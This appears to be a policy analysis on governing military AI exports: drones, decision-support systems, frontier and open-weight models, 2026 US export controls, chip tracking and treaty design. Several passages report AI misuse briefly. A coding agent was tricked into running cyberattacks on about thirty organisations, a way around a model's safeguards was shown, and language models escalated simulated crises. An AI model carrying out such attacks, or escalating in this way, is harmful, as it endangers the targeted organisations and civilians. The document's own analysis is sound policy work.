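Cloud companies can sometimes cut off a system that runs on their servers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli intelligence unit had used to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. A cloud company's refusal may therefore achieve little unless its competitors also refuse.

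End-use terms look more promising. A targeting system needs updates and specialist support, so a seller could require the buyer to record each target the system proposes, who approved it and how long the check took, and could stop its support if the buyer refused. A treaty based on the CCW experts' definition of an autonomous weapon would probably not cover these systems, because an officer still chooses the specific target, even if only by approving a name on a screen.

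### Frontier models

No middle power can currently train a frontier model on its own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Turkey could replace a Canadian camera turret within weeks because it was already developing a substitute, but it has no comparable substitute in frontier AI.

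Cyber operations are the best-documented hostile use of these models. In 2025 a group tricked a coding agent made by Anthropic, an American AI developer, into attacking roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The group didn't need to own the model because ordinary accounts gave it access.

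Frontier models could also plan an offensive or assign targets to hundreds of drones from a data centre far behind the front. But under heavy jamming, the drones would need their own recognition software for the last part of the flight. Armies also have reason to be careful about using these models for planning. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which older language models, playing national leaders, escalated simulated crises, in rare cases to nuclear strikes.

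A middle power that cannot train a frontier model can download an open-weight one. Developers of these models publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months. On these figures, withholding a closed model delays a determined buyer by months.

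The delay may be longer for specific military skills. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared an earlier version, Kimi K3, with the leading closed models. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. It failed all 41 tasks involving the most severe kind of software exploit, where the best closed models averaged about 20 successes. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack.

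Running a model costs far less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run capable open-weight models on its own infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. CSIS reports that Russia already adapts American, French and Chinese open-weight models for military use. A Turkish or Israeli company could do the same and sell the resulting planning software abroad. The ability to supply military applications could therefore spread much more widely than the ability to train frontier models.

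| Lever | Recognition software | Decision-support systems | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | weak, because small commercial computers are enough | weak | strong for training, weaker for running |
| Model weights | weak, because the files are tiny and easy to recreate | weak | strong until someone publishes or steals them |
| Cloud access | none, because the software runs on the weapon | useful if the buyer relies on a foreign cloud | strong for closed models, none for downloaded ones |
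| End-use terms | useful only with inspection | probably the best lever | useful for hosted models |
| Treaty | could limit use, but hard to verify | outside the CCW experts' definition | possible for large training runs |

### The American controls of 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it can cut off a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

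Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that a company, reportedly Amazon, had shown them. Anthropic said the test had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

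The order was legally new in two ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

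Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might control: a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and any access to it. Controlling only the weights would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers. A ban on all foreign access is much broader, and he thinks it could be justified only if the company's safeguards were inadequate. He accepts that the order had a plausible legal basis, but objects that it came without published standards or a defined process. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) raised similar questions about the wider AI industry in a letter to the department.

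Other critics expect such orders to drive customers away. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI if the United States can withhold its own at will. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised its borderless access. It also notes that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models.

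The June order cannot explain much of this. Developers need months to train a model, so the order could at most have influenced Z.ai's timing and advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the growth on OpenRouter must have come before it. Still, Turkey built its own drones, cameras and engines after being refused them, and governments that can afford an alternative to American AI now have a similar reason to build one.

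In November the United States returned to controlling chips. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China and Iran but not Turkey or Israel. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at roughly 760 H200 chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around chip controls. The rule also removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and its successor never enforced.

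### Chips that report where and how they are used

According to an estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. One response is to verify where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would allow verification through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's trade body called the requirements "potentially infeasible", while a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia representatives told him the company could meet them. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

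A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a second processor to each AI chip, sealed against tampering, that could prove facts about the chip's work or block forbidden tasks. Two countries that distrust each other could each supply one such processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

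Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. In one example, they take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the saboteur had altered only 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent. That could matter because a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model.

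*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using similar hardware to stop training runs above an agreed size, backed by licences and a worldwide register of chips. Neither plan would do much about recognition software. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape their system, and they think consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt. They consider this tolerable because they want to govern the most powerful models, but a drone needs only a small computer.

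### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Nuclear supply controls work partly because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main suppliers then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members agree to sell listed equipment only for civilian use and under international inspection, and inspectors can count and weigh the nuclear material.

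Even these controls did not keep designs secret. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But production held Libya back, as it did the Houthis with the Shahed, and Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes a large site, a great deal of electricity and equipment from a few suppliers. Unlike enriched uranium, a finished model can be copied, so a government that publishes or loses one has no way to take it back. Recognition software differs from nuclear weapons even in how it is made, because a small team can train it on ordinary computers.

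Verification is also harder. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system is safe or which targets it will choose. They add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development, and that AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Chips that report their use might verify the size of a training run but could not show how an army uses the finished model.

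### What each view recommends for AI

Supporters of restriction would limit access to advanced chips and the most capable models, and would attach strict conditions to targeting systems. The drone record suggests that restriction can work where there are few suppliers and substitutes take years to develop, as with turboprop engines, but that it is unlikely to keep small computers from armies. A company can switch off a hosted AI model at once, whereas a supplier cannot get a drone back just by asking. But the company cannot switch off a model once someone has downloaded its weights. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends several layers of control, on training as well as on access to finished models, because buyers will get around any single one.

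The United States has a stronger case for competing in hosted models than it had in drones, where its sales seem to have taken few customers from Turkey or China. An American company that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it and keep enforcing its terms. The United Arab Emirates, which once turned to China for armed drones, has accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American AI technology. But the June order made American models look less reliable, and a buyer planning a use that the terms forbid can download a Chinese model instead.

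Accepting the spread is the most realistic course for recognition software, which Russia and Ukraine can already make. Governments would then focus on defences and rules of use. For cyber operations, they could begin with ordinary precautions, because Woodward and Rogoyski find that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. For frontier models, however, accepting the spread would mean giving up controls on training while two countries still hold most of the computing power, a concentration the drone market did not have.

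Supporters of binding rules would ask states to keep a person in control of each attack, whichever kind of AI is involved. Such a rule could cover weapons that supply controls miss. But states have not agreed to negotiate it as a treaty, and compliance would depend on software settings that inspectors cannot see from outside. The rule would also need to specify how carefully an officer must check a proposed target, or an army could comply while its officers approved Lavender's suggestions in seconds.

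The exporters can argue that the June order proves their case for self-reliance. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China paid for their own systems. Drone exports helped Turkey become more independent, but its $10.5 billion of arms exports in 2025 would buy only two or three large chip clusters, not counting staff and electricity. Turkey and Israel will probably rely on foreign models for general-purpose AI while making much of their own targeting software.

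### Should middle powers be founding members?

None of the three exporters helped found the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and most of the drones they sell fall below its main threshold. Turkey's Akıncı exports suggest that membership doesn't guarantee restraint, but an AI regime that leaves out the sellers of targeting software would start, as the MTCR did, without suppliers whose exports it needs to limit.

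Which countries should found the regime depends on what it controls. A regime that controls large training runs needs the countries that make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It also needs countries through which chips might reach forbidden buyers. The November rule added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of that risk, and their customs officers would have to do much of the enforcement. China would have to join eventually, since it trains frontier models and publishes many of them.

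For recognition software and decision-support systems, Israel and Turkey matter more than most chip-making countries. Iran matters too, but the United States seems very unlikely to accept it as a founding member while UN sanctions and the aftermath of the 2026 war remain unresolved. Members could still limit what Iran buys.

Middle powers would expect something in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology for states that gave up nuclear weapons. An equivalent agreement for AI could guarantee members access to advanced models and chips, with notice and a right of appeal before any cut-off. Members might also want to help design the reporting chips and set the thresholds, and they might want American and Chinese weapons to face the same limits as their own. Israel would want to protect its secrets, and Turkey its source code and training data.

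Some of these demands would weaken the controls much more than others. The United States could promise reliable access without weakening them, although the promise would be more credible in a treaty than in a letter from the Commerce Department. If software were exempt from inspection, Israel and Turkey might join, but nobody could check whether the targeting systems they sold still required a person's approval. Requiring consensus would also let either country block stricter rules later, so the founders would do better to agree at the start that a large majority can change the technical limits.
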